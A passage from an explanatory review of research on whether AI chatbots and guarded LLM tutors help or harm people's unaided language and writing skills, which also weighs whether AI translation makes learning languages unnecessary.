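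Li did not test anyone's writing. The heavy users may have learned more, been better writers to begin with, or rated essays that AI had helped them write. The Chinese schoolchildren's homework marks show how easily someone could mistake AI-assisted work for a learner's own skill.

### Students who wrote their own first drafts

*A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) is the most direct test of whether editing with AI teaches people to write. It involved 93 first-year students in a compulsory English course in Japan. Five times in one semester, the students had 15 minutes to write a short essay in class under a teacher's supervision, and then revised it using a checklist. One group revised alone, while the other used the checklist to ask ChatGPT for feedback. The researchers scored only the first drafts, because those showed what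 students could write without help.

Thomas and Huntley had usable data from 49 students who edited alone and 42 who used ChatGPT. Each essay could earn up to four points, one each for length, vocabulary variety, keeping to the topic and grammatical accuracy. Between the first essay and the fourth, the average score rose from 2.77 to 2.97 for students who edited alone and from 2.82 to 2.97 for those who used ChatGPT. The difference in improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Thomas and Huntley left out the fifth essay because both groups did worse on it, which they attributed to a harder topic.

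The ChatGPT group did better on accuracy. Its errors fell from about 12 per 100 words to 10, while the other group's rose from about 10 to 14. ChatGPT may have taught them something, but the timetable could also explain the difference. The ChatGPT group had 45 minutes of silent reading in English just before writing, while the others wrote at the start of their English lessons. Thomas and Huntley planned to test this by swapping the time slots the following semester.

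So many students tried to use the free version of ChatGPT at once on the university network that it stopped working. The researchers had to let everyone revise at home, where some of the students who were supposed to edit alone may have used AI. The researchers also removed plagiarised first drafts from the ChatGPT group, which submitted more plagiarised work in the rest of the course as well. If the students who copied were weaker writers, removing their drafts would have made the group look better than it was.

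The scoring is also a poor measure of English. The variety score is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it tends to fall as essays get longer. In both groups, students lost slightly more points this way than they gained for writing more. Nearly all the improvement came from higher scores for keeping to the topic. The first essay was a self-introduction, and the researchers counted phrases like "Hello" as off-topic, so later essays could score higher just because they had fewer greetings. Without the topic score, neither group's average improved noticeably over the four essays.

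Thomas and Huntley take their results as evidence that ChatGPT polishes essays without improving the writer. The results are equally consistent with ChatGPT's editing doing no harm. Unlike the Chinese pupils who outsourced their homework, these students had to find their own words and build their own sentences every time. However, the measure was so crude that the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

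### Classes that improved

Huang and Chen (2026), in *Beyond grammar*, found a gain using a better test. They studied 53 undergraduates in East China who were learning Chinese as a second language at intermediate to advanced level. One class of 28 could use ChatGPT while writing their weekly compositions, and another class of 25 wrote theirs without outside help. The same teacher taught both classes and marked their work. In the first and eighth weeks, everyone wrote an essay in a supervised computer room with no internet access, so nobody could use AI during either test.

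Scores rose from 10.6 to 12.1 out of 15 in the ChatGPT class and from 10.4 to 11.0 in the other class. In the final test, the ChatGPT class was ahead by 0.61 to 0.73 SD in language, structure and content. It had gained most in content and least in language.

Huang and Chen guided the students closely. The ChatGPT class had two training sessions on asking for help and could talk to the model only in Chinese. The teacher handed out a planning sheet each week with sample questions, such as whether a particular transition between two ideas worked. Students were to use ChatGPT as a revision assistant, and the researchers checked the chat logs to make sure students did not simply paste in its text.

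It is hard to say how much of the gain came from ChatGPT, because the planning sheets also suggested useful phrases and structures, which might have helped on their own. The comparison class got no individual help while drafting, so the study cannot establish that ChatGPT is better than a teacher's advice at the same stage. Huang and Chen also used two existing classes instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes could have affected the result. The final test came straight after the six weeks of writing with ChatGPT, so the study cannot establish whether the gain lasted.

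Some students were worried despite the improvement. Five of the 12 the researchers interviewed mentioned becoming dependent or writing formulaically. One said they had become lazy and stopped editing on their own. A class can evidently improve on average while some students develop bad habits.

*AI-Powered Writing in the EFL Classroom* (Aghajanzadeh Kiasi and Pourhosein Gilakjani, 2026) reports a larger gain that was still present two weeks later. The learners were 56 intermediate students of English, aged 17 to 26, at a language institute in Rasht, Iran. In the ChatGPT group, learners wrote a short text, had the model correct it, discussed the corrections with their teacher and then wrote a new text on a related topic. The other group wrote and rewrote texts with the teacher's corrections. After eight weeks, the ChatGPT group averaged 17.70 and the other group 15.23. Two weeks later, the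 averages were 17.20 and 14.12.

The teaching method is sensible, since learners had to compare their own sentences with the corrected ones and use what they noticed. But the paper does not state whether learners could use AI during the tests, and its numbers contradict one another. After eight weeks, the two averages differ by 2.47 points, but the statistical test gives a difference of 1.47. For the later test, the corresponding figures are 3.08 and 0.95. The paper also gives the teacher-corrected group's total marks after eight weeks as 228.5, but it reports that all 28 learners scored at least 13, which would make the total at least 364. Until someone explains these figures, the study adds almost nothing to the evidence that AI improves unaided writing.

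### Testing after two weeks

A learner who has just read a good model answer can repeat parts of it for a while, so a delayed test is a better check of what they have learned. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* describes two randomised experiments at Komazawa University in Tokyo. In each one, some students could use Google's chatbot during a learning activity and the others could not. Fourteen days later, everyone did a task on the same topic without AI.

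In the first experiment, 50 students practised writing essays. Two weeks later, the students who had used the chatbot scored 6.50 on average and the others 6.23, which is practically no difference. In the second, 65 students learned to write references. Those who had used the chatbot scored 5.98 on average and the others 7.54. The chatbot group's score was 1.3 standard deviations lower, a very large difference for a single session.

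The researchers suggest that the difference lies in the rules. References have to follow a strict format that is tedious to apply, so students probably let the chatbot apply it and never learned it, whereas an essay has no such rules. Neither experiment set out to teach a language, but the explanation would also apply to the parts of a language that have strict rules. For example, a learner of German has to choose the right ending for an adjective from a fixed set, and a chatbot can do it for her instantly. If the researchers are right, she might lose more by letting the chatbot choose the endings than by asking it for comments on her argument. Only an experiment with language learners could confirm this.

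### Why averages across studies are unreliable

Because the many small studies have conflicting results, the obvious solution is to combine them in a meta-analysis. For each study, a researcher divides the difference between the AI group's and the comparison group's mean scores by the standard deviation of the scores, which makes studies with different tests comparable. The researcher then averages the results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. This works well when the studies address roughly the same question.

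The best-known meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning was retracted nearly a year after publication because of discrepancies in the analysis. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published it in May 2025, concluding from 51 studies that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance. Readers had opened the paper almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026). The journal said that Wang and Fan had not responded to its messages. Strömberg and colleagues still cited the paper in June 2026.

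Ilkka Tuomi, who studies AI in education, had criticised the paper before the retraction. He pointed out that some of the 51 studies came from low-quality journals, and possibly from predatory ones, which publish almost anything for a fee. Wang and Fan had also used the same search terms as an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, including its spelling mistakes. Tuomi considers the pooled result of that analysis meaningless too, because its studies differ so much. Ben Williamson, who researches digital education at the University of Edinburgh, doubted that dozens of good studies could have been done and published in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's launch.

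Many studies test learners while they have AI, a problem that even a careful meta-analysis would face. Thomas and Huntley give the example of a 2024 study by Rahmi and colleagues, in which four undergraduates wrote drafts alone and then improved them with an AI writing assistant. The final texts used a wider vocabulary, and the researchers counted this as better performance by the learners. In another study, by Tseng and Lin, students asked ChatGPT to write a complete six-paragraph autobiography that readers would not be able to tell was written by AI. The researchers reported that the students' writing had improved significantly.

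In the Chinese school data, AI raised pupils' homework marks by 1.9 SD and lowered the same pupils' exam marks by 1.4 SD. A meta-analysis could therefore record a large benefit or a large harm from this study, depending on which marks it used.

Research on machine translation has the same difficulty. Thomas and Huntley describe a 2022 study by Birdsell, in which 17 students wrote one essay each, some with the translation program DeepL. Birdsell warned that teachers may give lower marks to students who write without such tools. He also thought that students who paste in their writing and use the translation unchanged learn very little. That seems likely, but one essay per student cannot show what they learned.

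The comparison groups vary as well. Huang and Chen compared ChatGPT with no help while drafting, and the Iranian researchers compared it with a teacher's corrections. A positive result in the first case might mean only that some feedback is better than none. Averaging the two results would not show whether ChatGPT is better than no help or better than a teacher. Good comparisons are also scarce. *The 50 percent problem* cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which used methods that could show cause and effect.

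Finally, journals are more likely to publish studies that find a difference, which exaggerates the average effect when the studies are small. With 28 learners in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.54 SD to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true benefit of ChatGPT were 0.2 SD and only significant results in its favour were published, every published study of that size would report an effect of at least 0.54 SD, and their average would be well over twice the true benefit. Huang and Chen's effects of 0.61 to 0.73 are just above the threshold for classes as small as theirs. They may be accurate, but a much smaller true effect could also have produced them.

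The analysis of language learning that found the strongest gains in writing and speaking is separate from Wang and Fan's, though both covered 51 studies. Its figure for writing needs particular care, because learners can easily leave the AI's sentences in the text that researchers mark.

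## When AI tutoring raises unaided skill

The Chinese schoolchildren and Huang and Chen's students both used ordinary chatbots, but on tests without AI the schoolchildren did worse and the students did better. Much therefore seems to depend on what learners ask the AI to do and what it does when they get stuck.

### How a tutor differs from an answer machine

An answer machine gives a learner the finished sentence, while a tutor gives her just enough help to produce it herself. Suppose Lucía writes "I live here since three years", following the Spanish *vivo aquí desde hace tres años*. An answer machine returns "I have lived here for three years". She has to notice for herself that the tense and the preposition have changed, and if she is in a hurry she will just copy the sentence.

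A tutor starts from the learner's attempt. It tells her that the meaning is clear but the verb tense and the word before "three years" are wrong, and leaves her to fix them. She tries "I have lived here since three years". The tutor explains that "since" needs a starting point, such as 2023, and asks whether "three years" is one. She changes it to "for", and the tutor asks how long she has had her job, which makes her build the same kind of sentence again. This takes a couple of minutes instead of a couple of seconds, but she has practised what she would have to do in an unaided test.

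If Lucía were still stuck, the tutor would explain the rule and eventually give her the answer. Over the following weeks it should give less help. At first it might name the type of error, later mention only that a sentence contains an error, and finally wait until she has checked the whole paragraph. Teachers call this fading. Without it, a learner may get good at responding to hints but never learn to find her own errors.

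In *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, Šekrst and Kovačić (2026) gave ChatGPT 20 sentences containing typical errors by Croatian biotechnology students. Without further instructions, ChatGPT corrected the sentences but did not explain the errors. Learners easily overlook such corrections, which are known as recasts.

Good feedback also requires judgement about what to leave out. Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, suggest telling a learner that her paragraph has three subject-verb agreement errors and asking her to find them. They warn that correcting every small mistake can make learners anxious and hide the errors that matter. A tutor should also work out why an error happened. Someone who uses the wrong past tense may not know the verb form, or may know it but misunderstand when to use it, and these problems need different help.

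A teacher in the room can supply some of this judgement and see when a pupil has stopped trying. Teachers can also build checks into the work. *From tool to scaffold* describes a writing course in which Saudi learners of English logged how they used AI and checked its output. The students reported only moderate reliance on AI, though learners do not always judge their own reliance accurately.

### A guarded tutor against an open chatbot

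The clearest test of these features comes from maths. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, some had an open chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and some had a guarded tutor. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4.

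The researchers instructed the guarded tutor to ask for a pupil's own work before helping, to start by giving as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. Teachers also supplied the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes, with advice on how to respond to them.

| Average score, out of 100 | Notes and textbook | Open chatbot | Guarded tutor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
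| Practice problems | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

The open chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor avoided almost all of that loss, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than they would have with a textbook, even though their practice scores had more than doubled.

Copying seems to have caused most of the harm. The open chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no sign that its faulty reasoning lowered pupils' marks on the matching exam questions. It should have done so if pupils had been studying its solutions. The most common message to the open chatbot was "What is the answer?" Pupils with the guarded tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly attempted the problems themselves or asked for help with a step.

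Pupils with the open chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had.

The guarded tutor combined hints with teacher-written solutions, so the experiment cannot show which of the two protected the pupils. Every exam question also closely resembled a practice problem the pupils had just seen, so the exam was a better test of whether they had done the practice than of lasting skill.

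### Asking for explanations

An open chatbot does not always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly assigned students to a room where they could use ChatGPT or any other AI, or to one where they could use only ordinary websites and the library. Everyone then took a short test without help, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

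On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI averaged 63% and the others 56%, a difference of 0.27 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of this gain, since about 17% of the students with AI access broke the rules during the test, compared with 5% of the others. A week later, the AI group was still five points ahead on a longer test. This was again a difference of 0.27 SD because scores on the second test varied less.

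The researchers then read the chat logs. About half of the students who used AI had mostly asked it to explain things, and about a third had mostly asked it to write for them. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was ahead of the students without AI.

| Lead over students without AI | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day (with AI) | Essay, a week later (without AI) |
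| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for explanations | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Had AI do the writing | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later. Those who asked for explanations kept more of their lead on the test, and their second essays were somewhat better than those of students without AI. But there were only a few dozen students of each type, and the leads a week later were all small enough to be due to chance. Students also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

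The same problem affects *Beyond Access* (2026), which grouped students in a statistics course by how they had actually used an LLM. On a quiz without help, students who had used one in a guided way scored 23 points higher than those who had not used one and 16 points higher than those who had used one freely, though the 16-point gap could be due to chance. The researchers found no such advantage during practice.

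A randomised trial in programming gives firmer support for help with errors. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that Pankiewicz and Baker gave some of their 248 students LLM feedback on error messages, in addition to the standard feedback everyone got. When the researchers switched the LLM off two months later, the students who had used it finished their assignments in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others.

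Neither the Turkish experiment nor the Middlebury one taught a language, which matters most for the Middlebury result. An explanation of carbon capture gives a student most of what she needs to answer questions about it, but a learner of English can understand the difference between "since" and "for" and still get them wrong in conversation, because in DeKeyser's view she also needs a great deal of practice. Asking for explanations will probably help more with grammar tests and careful writing than with speaking.

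The time limit matters too. The Middlebury students had no reason to hurry. They spent as long on the task with AI as without it, using the time they saved on drafting to read and search for information. The Chinese schoolchildren, by contrast, used AI to finish their homework sooner. Contractor and Reyes caution that their results do not mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

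### Trials that taught English

The largest trial of an LLM tutor for English took place in Benin City, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, from nine public schools. About half of those eligible signed up, and the researchers randomly selected participants from among them. In June and July 2024, those selected could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4.

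Each session covered a topic from the English curriculum. A teacher gave the students a starting prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor and help them learn instead of just giving answers. The teacher walked around the room to keep pairs on task but did not teach the lesson. At the end, students discussed what they had learned and what they had found difficult. The teachers had attended a three-day course on using the tool and its risks, including over-reliance.

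Students then took a supervised multiple-choice test on paper. Those offered the programme scored 0.23 SD higher in English than those who were not. On the whole test, which also included questions about AI and digital skills, they scored 0.31 SD higher. The larger number gets more attention but is less relevant to language learning, since the programme gave students hours of experience with AI that the others did not have. The most persuasive result is from the schools' own end-of-term English exam, which covered more than the programme had. The AI group scored 0.21 SD higher on that exam.

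### Was it the AI or the extra time?

The comparison group went to its normal English classes and had no after-school programme. The AI group went to the same classes and was also offered up to 18 extra hours of English, of which students attended 72% on average. During those hours they had a teacher supervising them and a partner to work with. The trial therefore shows that the whole programme worked, but not how much of the gain came from the AI. To measure that, researchers would need another group that spent the same afternoons with a teacher and a textbook.

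There is reason to think some of the gain came from the extra time. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India whose students gained 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months, using older teaching software without an LLM. The Nigerian students gained as much in English in six weeks, which might be evidence that the LLM helped, but the programmes used different tests and cannot be compared closely.

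The size of the gain is also uncertain because many students missed the final test. Of the students offered a place, 64% took the test, compared with 50% of the others. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of the AI group, its average would be too high. When the researchers assumed that the extra test-takers in the AI group were its strongest students, the gain shrank but did not disappear. Much of the gain also came from one large school. Without it, the gain on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

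De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of sessions could produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that each additional session would help as much as the earlier ones did. Six weeks of data cannot establish that assumption, and few educational programmes have effects so large.

### Homework with a tutor in Italy

In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) avoided the problem of extra lessons by changing only the homework. They worked with 76 students in four classes at a technical school in Verona, all with the same English teacher. For eight weeks, half of each class did their usual exercises online, and the other half did the same exercises in a chat with GPT-4. The teacher wrote a short description of each exercise and its purpose, which the researchers used to tell GPT-4 how to tutor.

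Students who had the tutor gained 0.25 SD more between the first and last tests than students without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Third-year students, who were about 16, gained 0.60 SD more with the tutor, while fifth-year students gained nothing extra.

The homework probably explains the difference. The younger students practised grammar, such as conditionals and the passive, where there is usually one right answer, so GPT-4 could check each attempt immediately. Older students wrote answers about literature and history, then took a multiple-choice test that did not suit that work. If so, the gain applies to grammar exercises and may not extend to writing or conversation.

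Even the third-year result is fragile. Vanzo and colleagues tested only for a benefit, which makes it easier to find one. The result would not be significant under the more usual test, which also allows for harm. The comparison group also received no feedback on its homework, and a teacher's written corrections might have worked as well as the tutor.

The chats suggest that students were doing the work themselves. By an automated count, they solved about 60% of the questions on the first try, and GPT-4 revealed the answer to about a quarter, typically after two attempts. Third-year students who typed more also tended to gain more. The researchers could not stop anyone from using ChatGPT separately, and several students in both groups said they had done so.

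Neither English trial compared a guarded tutor with an open chatbot, so the Turkish finding still needs testing with language learners. There is also little evidence on whether gains last. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on LLM tutors and found that many studies judged the quality of the teaching, far fewer measured what people learned, and fewer still tested learners later or on new tasks.

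It is also unclear who benefits most. In Nigeria, students who already had better marks gained more, and at Middlebury the weakest quarter of students gained almost nothing. In Verona, students with low initial scores caught up, but so did those in the comparison group, because students who do badly on one test through bad luck tend to do better on the next. The weakest learners may therefore not gain the most from a tutor, even though they have the most to learn.

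### Wrong and misleading explanations

Grammar correction is now reliable for common errors in English. Šekrst and Kovačić tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 39 grammatical errors, and every model corrected at least 38. In Verona, GPT-4 made mistakes in fewer than 0.5% of about 4,000 messages, according to the researchers' own check. Accuracy is probably lower in languages with much less training text.

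The models did less well with wording that was grammatical but wrong for the setting. One test sentence used "heart and blood vessel diseases" where a biotechnologist would write "cardiovascular diseases". GPT-4o, an older model, left the phrase alone, so a student would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Across five such sentences, the models caught 11% to 79% of the unsuitable terms, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company.

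A teacher could fix most of this with a better prompt. When the instructions gave the subject, the lesson topic and the kind of writing required, GPT-4o found 17 of 18 terms instead of 4. The test used only five sentences, so the exact numbers mean little, but the improvement was very large. But a learner who does not know that a phrase sounds unprofessional probably won't know what to put in the prompt.

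A model can also correct a sentence properly and still mislead the learner about the rule. Šekrst and Kovačić included a sentence that began "Neither the results nor the methodology suggests". Grammarians disagree about whether the verb should be "suggests" or "suggest". GPT-4o chose different forms under different settings and never mentioned the disagreement, so a learner who saw both could reasonably conclude that she had misunderstood something. GPT-5 was more useful because it chose "suggests" and explained why.

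Knight and colleagues are particularly concerned about confident explanations of ambiguous errors. If a learner writes "he go yesterday", a model might explain subject-verb agreement when she needs to learn the past tense. She would then change it to "he goes yesterday" and believe that she had understood. They do not report how often models do this. Most of them work for Oxford University Press, which publishes language courses, so they know the subject well but also have a commercial interest in it.

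### Study modes and the open chatbot next door

Companies have started building tutoring into their chatbots. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of giving an answer straight away (Campus Technology, *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, 2025). This is the same kind of safeguard the Turkish tutor used. According to OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*, the mode consists of special instructions to the model, which the company wrote with teachers and other specialists. Unlike the Turkish tutor, it does not include a teacher's solutions to the pupil's exercises.

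Early impressions of ChatGPT's study mode were mixed. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* (2025), educator Leon Furze describes asking it to help him understand "synecdoche", a figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. It asked him several questions at once, then started a quiz before he could answer. This fault is easy to fix, and OpenAI may well have fixed it since.

OpenAI has also run a randomised study with more than 300 college students. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* summarises the results as mixed, with gains over traditional methods in microeconomics but not in neuroscience. It also expresses scepticism about OpenAI's decision to devise its own measure of learning. Because OpenAI sells the product and neither subject was a language, learners of English or Spanish have little evidence to rely on until independent researchers test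 the mode with them.

A harder problem is that learners can switch study mode off. Furze points out that nothing stops a bored or frustrated student from returning to the ordinary chatbot. Bastani and colleagues blocked other websites, and staff watched the class to make sure pupils did not get round the block. A teenager doing homework alone has no such supervision, so the guarded tutor may work less well at home than it did in the Turkish classroom.

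Students may also prefer the tool that teaches them less. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) gave graduate robotics students one of two LLM tutors for six weeks. One asked questions that led students to reason for themselves, and the other made them improve their requests before it would help. Students rated the questioning tutor lower for learning, although by the last session those using it were gaining more. But they had started that session behind, so some of the gain may have been due to chance, and they finished only slightly ahead.

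The students' later behaviour was more encouraging. For a three-week project, 52 of them chose to use a chatbot without any tutoring instructions. Of the 29 who had worked with the questioning tutor, 13 mostly asked the chatbot to help them understand the material, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. Project teams with more students who worked this way also got higher marks in an oral exam. A guarded tutor might therefore be worth using even if learners later abandon it, because some keep the habit of asking for explanations. However, these were graduate students who had volunteered, and a school pupil with an essay due the next day has stronger reasons to ask for the answer.

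## Whether unaided skill still matters when AI can translate

A guarded tutor takes more time and effort than an open chatbot, and the extra effort is worthwhile only if the learner will need the language without AI. Someone could accept that pupils who let AI do their homework do worse in closed-book exams and still ask why that matters, since they will always have AI.

### The calculator argument

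Few people mind that adults have forgotten long division, because every phone has a calculator. Vancell, in *Generative AI in Language Education*, reports that scholars now speak of a "calculator moment" in language teaching. Suppose Lucía has moved to England and has to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. With an AI model, she can send a clear, polite letter in a minute. Without it, she would take half an hour to write a worse one. If she always has the model with her, her unaided English seems to matter about as much as her ability to do long division.

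The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this view a deeper basis in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there, as other people would recall it. They argued that the address counts as something Otto believes, because he always has the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. By the same reasoning, a person wearing a good enough translation earpiece more or less knows English.

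AI translation can replace a learner's own skill only if she always has the tool and it keeps up with whatever she is doing. She must also be able to rely on the output or check it, and the translated words must be what she wanted from the language. Any of these conditions can fail separately, so AI translation may be enough for reading a menu but not for a job interview.

AI's ability to translate is also an odd reason to let it do the homework in a language course, because people who can get everything they want from a language through translation don't need the course.

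### Having the tool at hand

Access to AI translation is nearly constant for written text. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can translate a letter or a web page, usually for free.

Live speech is more demanding. Timekettle's W4 Plus translation earbuds, announced in September 2026, handle 52 languages but only 13 language pairs offline, according to *These earbuds may be the only translation tool you need overseas* (Rao, 2026). Fifty-two languages make 1,326 possible pairs, so about 1% work without a connection, though these are presumably among the most popular. The earbuds last a little over three hours per charge, and the standard version needs a monthly subscription for some features. Someone working an eight-hour shift in a second language would have to stop repeatedly to recharge them. Batteries and offline models will probably improve, so these limits are the weakest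 objection to the calculator argument in the long run.

Closed-book exams are a different kind of exception, because the people who ban the tools could choose to allow them. In a comment on Language on the Move's *Are language technologies counterproductive to learning?*, the linguist Ingrid Piller wrote that it seemed punitive to let students use any technology while they study and then give them pen-and-paper exams. Whether a ban makes sense depends on what the result is for. For example, a university that needs to know who can follow a seminar cannot find out from an exam that allows translation.

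### Speed in live talk

Reported delays for live translation vary. The Chinese company iFLYTEK advertises a two-second delay for its earbuds, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *iFLYTEK AI Translation Earbuds Break the Language Barrier with 2-Second Low-Latency Interpretation*. When Jennings (2026) tested a different product in *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review*, spoken translation took about seven seconds, although translated text appeared almost at once. He thought the translations were excellent, but found that the earbuds needed a good signal and that background noise could slow them down.

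Seven seconds is a long time to wait for a translation in conversation, where people usually answer in well under a second. If two people each speak 20 times and wait seven seconds after every turn, they spend nearly five minutes waiting. They might accept that at a ticket office, but among friends the subject would have changed before the translation arrived.

Better engineering cannot remove all of the delay in live translation. A German speaker can say *Ich habe den Brief gestern*, literally "I have the letter yesterday", before adding *geschrieben* (written) or *verbrannt* (burned). English needs the verb earlier, so a human or machine interpreter has to wait for it or guess. Reading captions is faster, but the listener then looks at a screen instead of the speaker.

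Reviewers also differ on whether translation earbuds are ready. Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, concluded that Apple's version was neither instant nor perfect but made no embarrassing mistakes. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, advised buyers to expect less than the makers claim and called the technology "far from mature". Both can be right, since travellers' requests are simpler than most conversations.

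### Judging the output

A calculator user who gets 4,000 for 38 times 11 can see that something is wrong, because 40 times 10 is 400. A Spanish speaker who reads no English can't check a translated letter this way. She can have another model translate it back into Spanish, which will reveal a wrong date or a missing "not". But this probably won't reveal that the letter sounds rude, or that it contains an awkward phrase like "heart and blood vessel diseases", which translates back into normal Spanish.

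Checking a machine translation thoroughly takes a lot of skill. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that many translation agencies now have a machine produce the first version and pay people to correct it. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, said this was "two or three times harder" than translating because he has to examine both texts at once. Rawson objects to the lower pay for this work, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, if thorough checking is hard for a professional, a beginner has little chance of doing it well.

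Defenders can reply that people rely on plenty of experts they cannot check, such as mechanics and pharmacists. Some businesses evidently agree, since the Financial Times also reports that more companies are dropping the human check. Whether that is sensible depends on how serious a mistake would be and who would notice it. Lucía could lose her deposit over a mistranslated clause in a lease, which is more serious than a few viewers being puzzled by a mistranslated line of TV dialogue.

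Judging a translation mainly requires reading, which is easier to learn than writing. A learner who reads English well can let a model write her emails and catch most of what it gets wrong. The comparison with calculators works here because she keeps the skill needed to check the tool. But she must first have learned to read well, so this is a poor argument for handing over reading practice too.

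### What employers pay for

If translation tools can replace language skills, employers should want those skills less. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tested this in a 2025 study of the United States, where Google had released Translate as a phone app in 2010. They compared employment and job advertisements across 695 local labour markets that differed in how much people used it.

In *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, Frey reports that where machine translation was used more, fewer people worked as translators and demand fell for all the language skills studied, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey estimates that the country studied gained about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without machine translation. Demand for languages fell less in IT and engineering, which Frey thinks is because advanced technical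 jobs involve complex conversations in which fluency still helps.

Places where many people use Google Translate may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants. To deal with this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but should not affect jobs in any other way. It gave a similar result for translators. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

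An older OECD study, *Not lost in translation*, seems to contradict this. It used online job vacancies in ten countries from 2015 to 2019 and, according to Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, found that translation apps had not reduced vacancies for language professionals. Both findings can be true, because vacancies can hold steady or rise and still be fewer than they would have been without the apps. Frey notes that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, even as translators lost ground.

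LLMs appear to have reduced translators' work and pay. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with similar freelancers in construction design and found that translators took on 9% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. The Financial Times, citing the Online Labour Index, reports that new translation projects on major freelance sites fell by almost half in the two years after the release. Translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak. One agency cut its subtitling rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of TV when it switched to correcting machine output.

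These figures are good evidence for the calculator argument, because the employers' own money is at stake. But they show only that machine translation is good enough for its price, not that it is as good as human translation. They also concern people who sell their language skills. An engineer may still benefit from speaking Mandarin with her suppliers, even if no advertisement for her job mentions the language.

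### Are people giving up on languages?

Enrolment figures add no support to the argument, because the latest count available in June 2026 ended in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. According to Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023), enrolment in languages other than English at US colleges fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021. This was the largest fall since the Modern Language Association, a scholarly society, began its count. Total student numbers fell by only 8%, according to AAC&U's *Lost in Translation* (2026).

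Earlier tools such as Google Translate may have contributed, but they do not explain the pattern well. German fell by 33.6% and Arabic by 27.4%, while Korean rose by 38.3%, even though translation apps handle Korean too. The popularity of Korean music and television is a more likely explanation. Language Magazine also reports that more than a third of programmes held steady or grew.

In England, policy has strongly affected how many pupils study languages. Languages stopped being compulsory for 14- to 16-year-olds in 2004, before Google Translate existed. *Language GCSEs in English schools* (Bowler, 2026) reports that by 2025, entries for language GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, averaged one for every two pupils. The average was 0.69 per pupil in London and 0.42 in the North East. Across the EU, 97.9% of upper secondary pupils study a foreign language, although they have the same translation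 apps. *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years* (Kenney, 2026) reports a sharp recent fall in French entries too. AI could be part of the reason, but computing entries also fell, so there may be several reasons why pupils' choices are changing.

China has the clearest case of universities reacting to AI. Ma Jiangbo's commentary *这是今年跌得最惨的专业* ("This year's hardest-hit degree", 2026) reports that East China Normal University stopped admitting undergraduates to translation and German in 2025. It adds that Beijing Language and Culture University closed seven tracks of its master's degree in translation to new students, and that the University of Science and Technology of China plans to end its English degree. Ma attributes this to AI and says that foreign-language graduates were already less likely than average to find work or further study. Lin Tao's *外语专业“遇冷”* (2026) calls AI only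 a catalyst for the decline.

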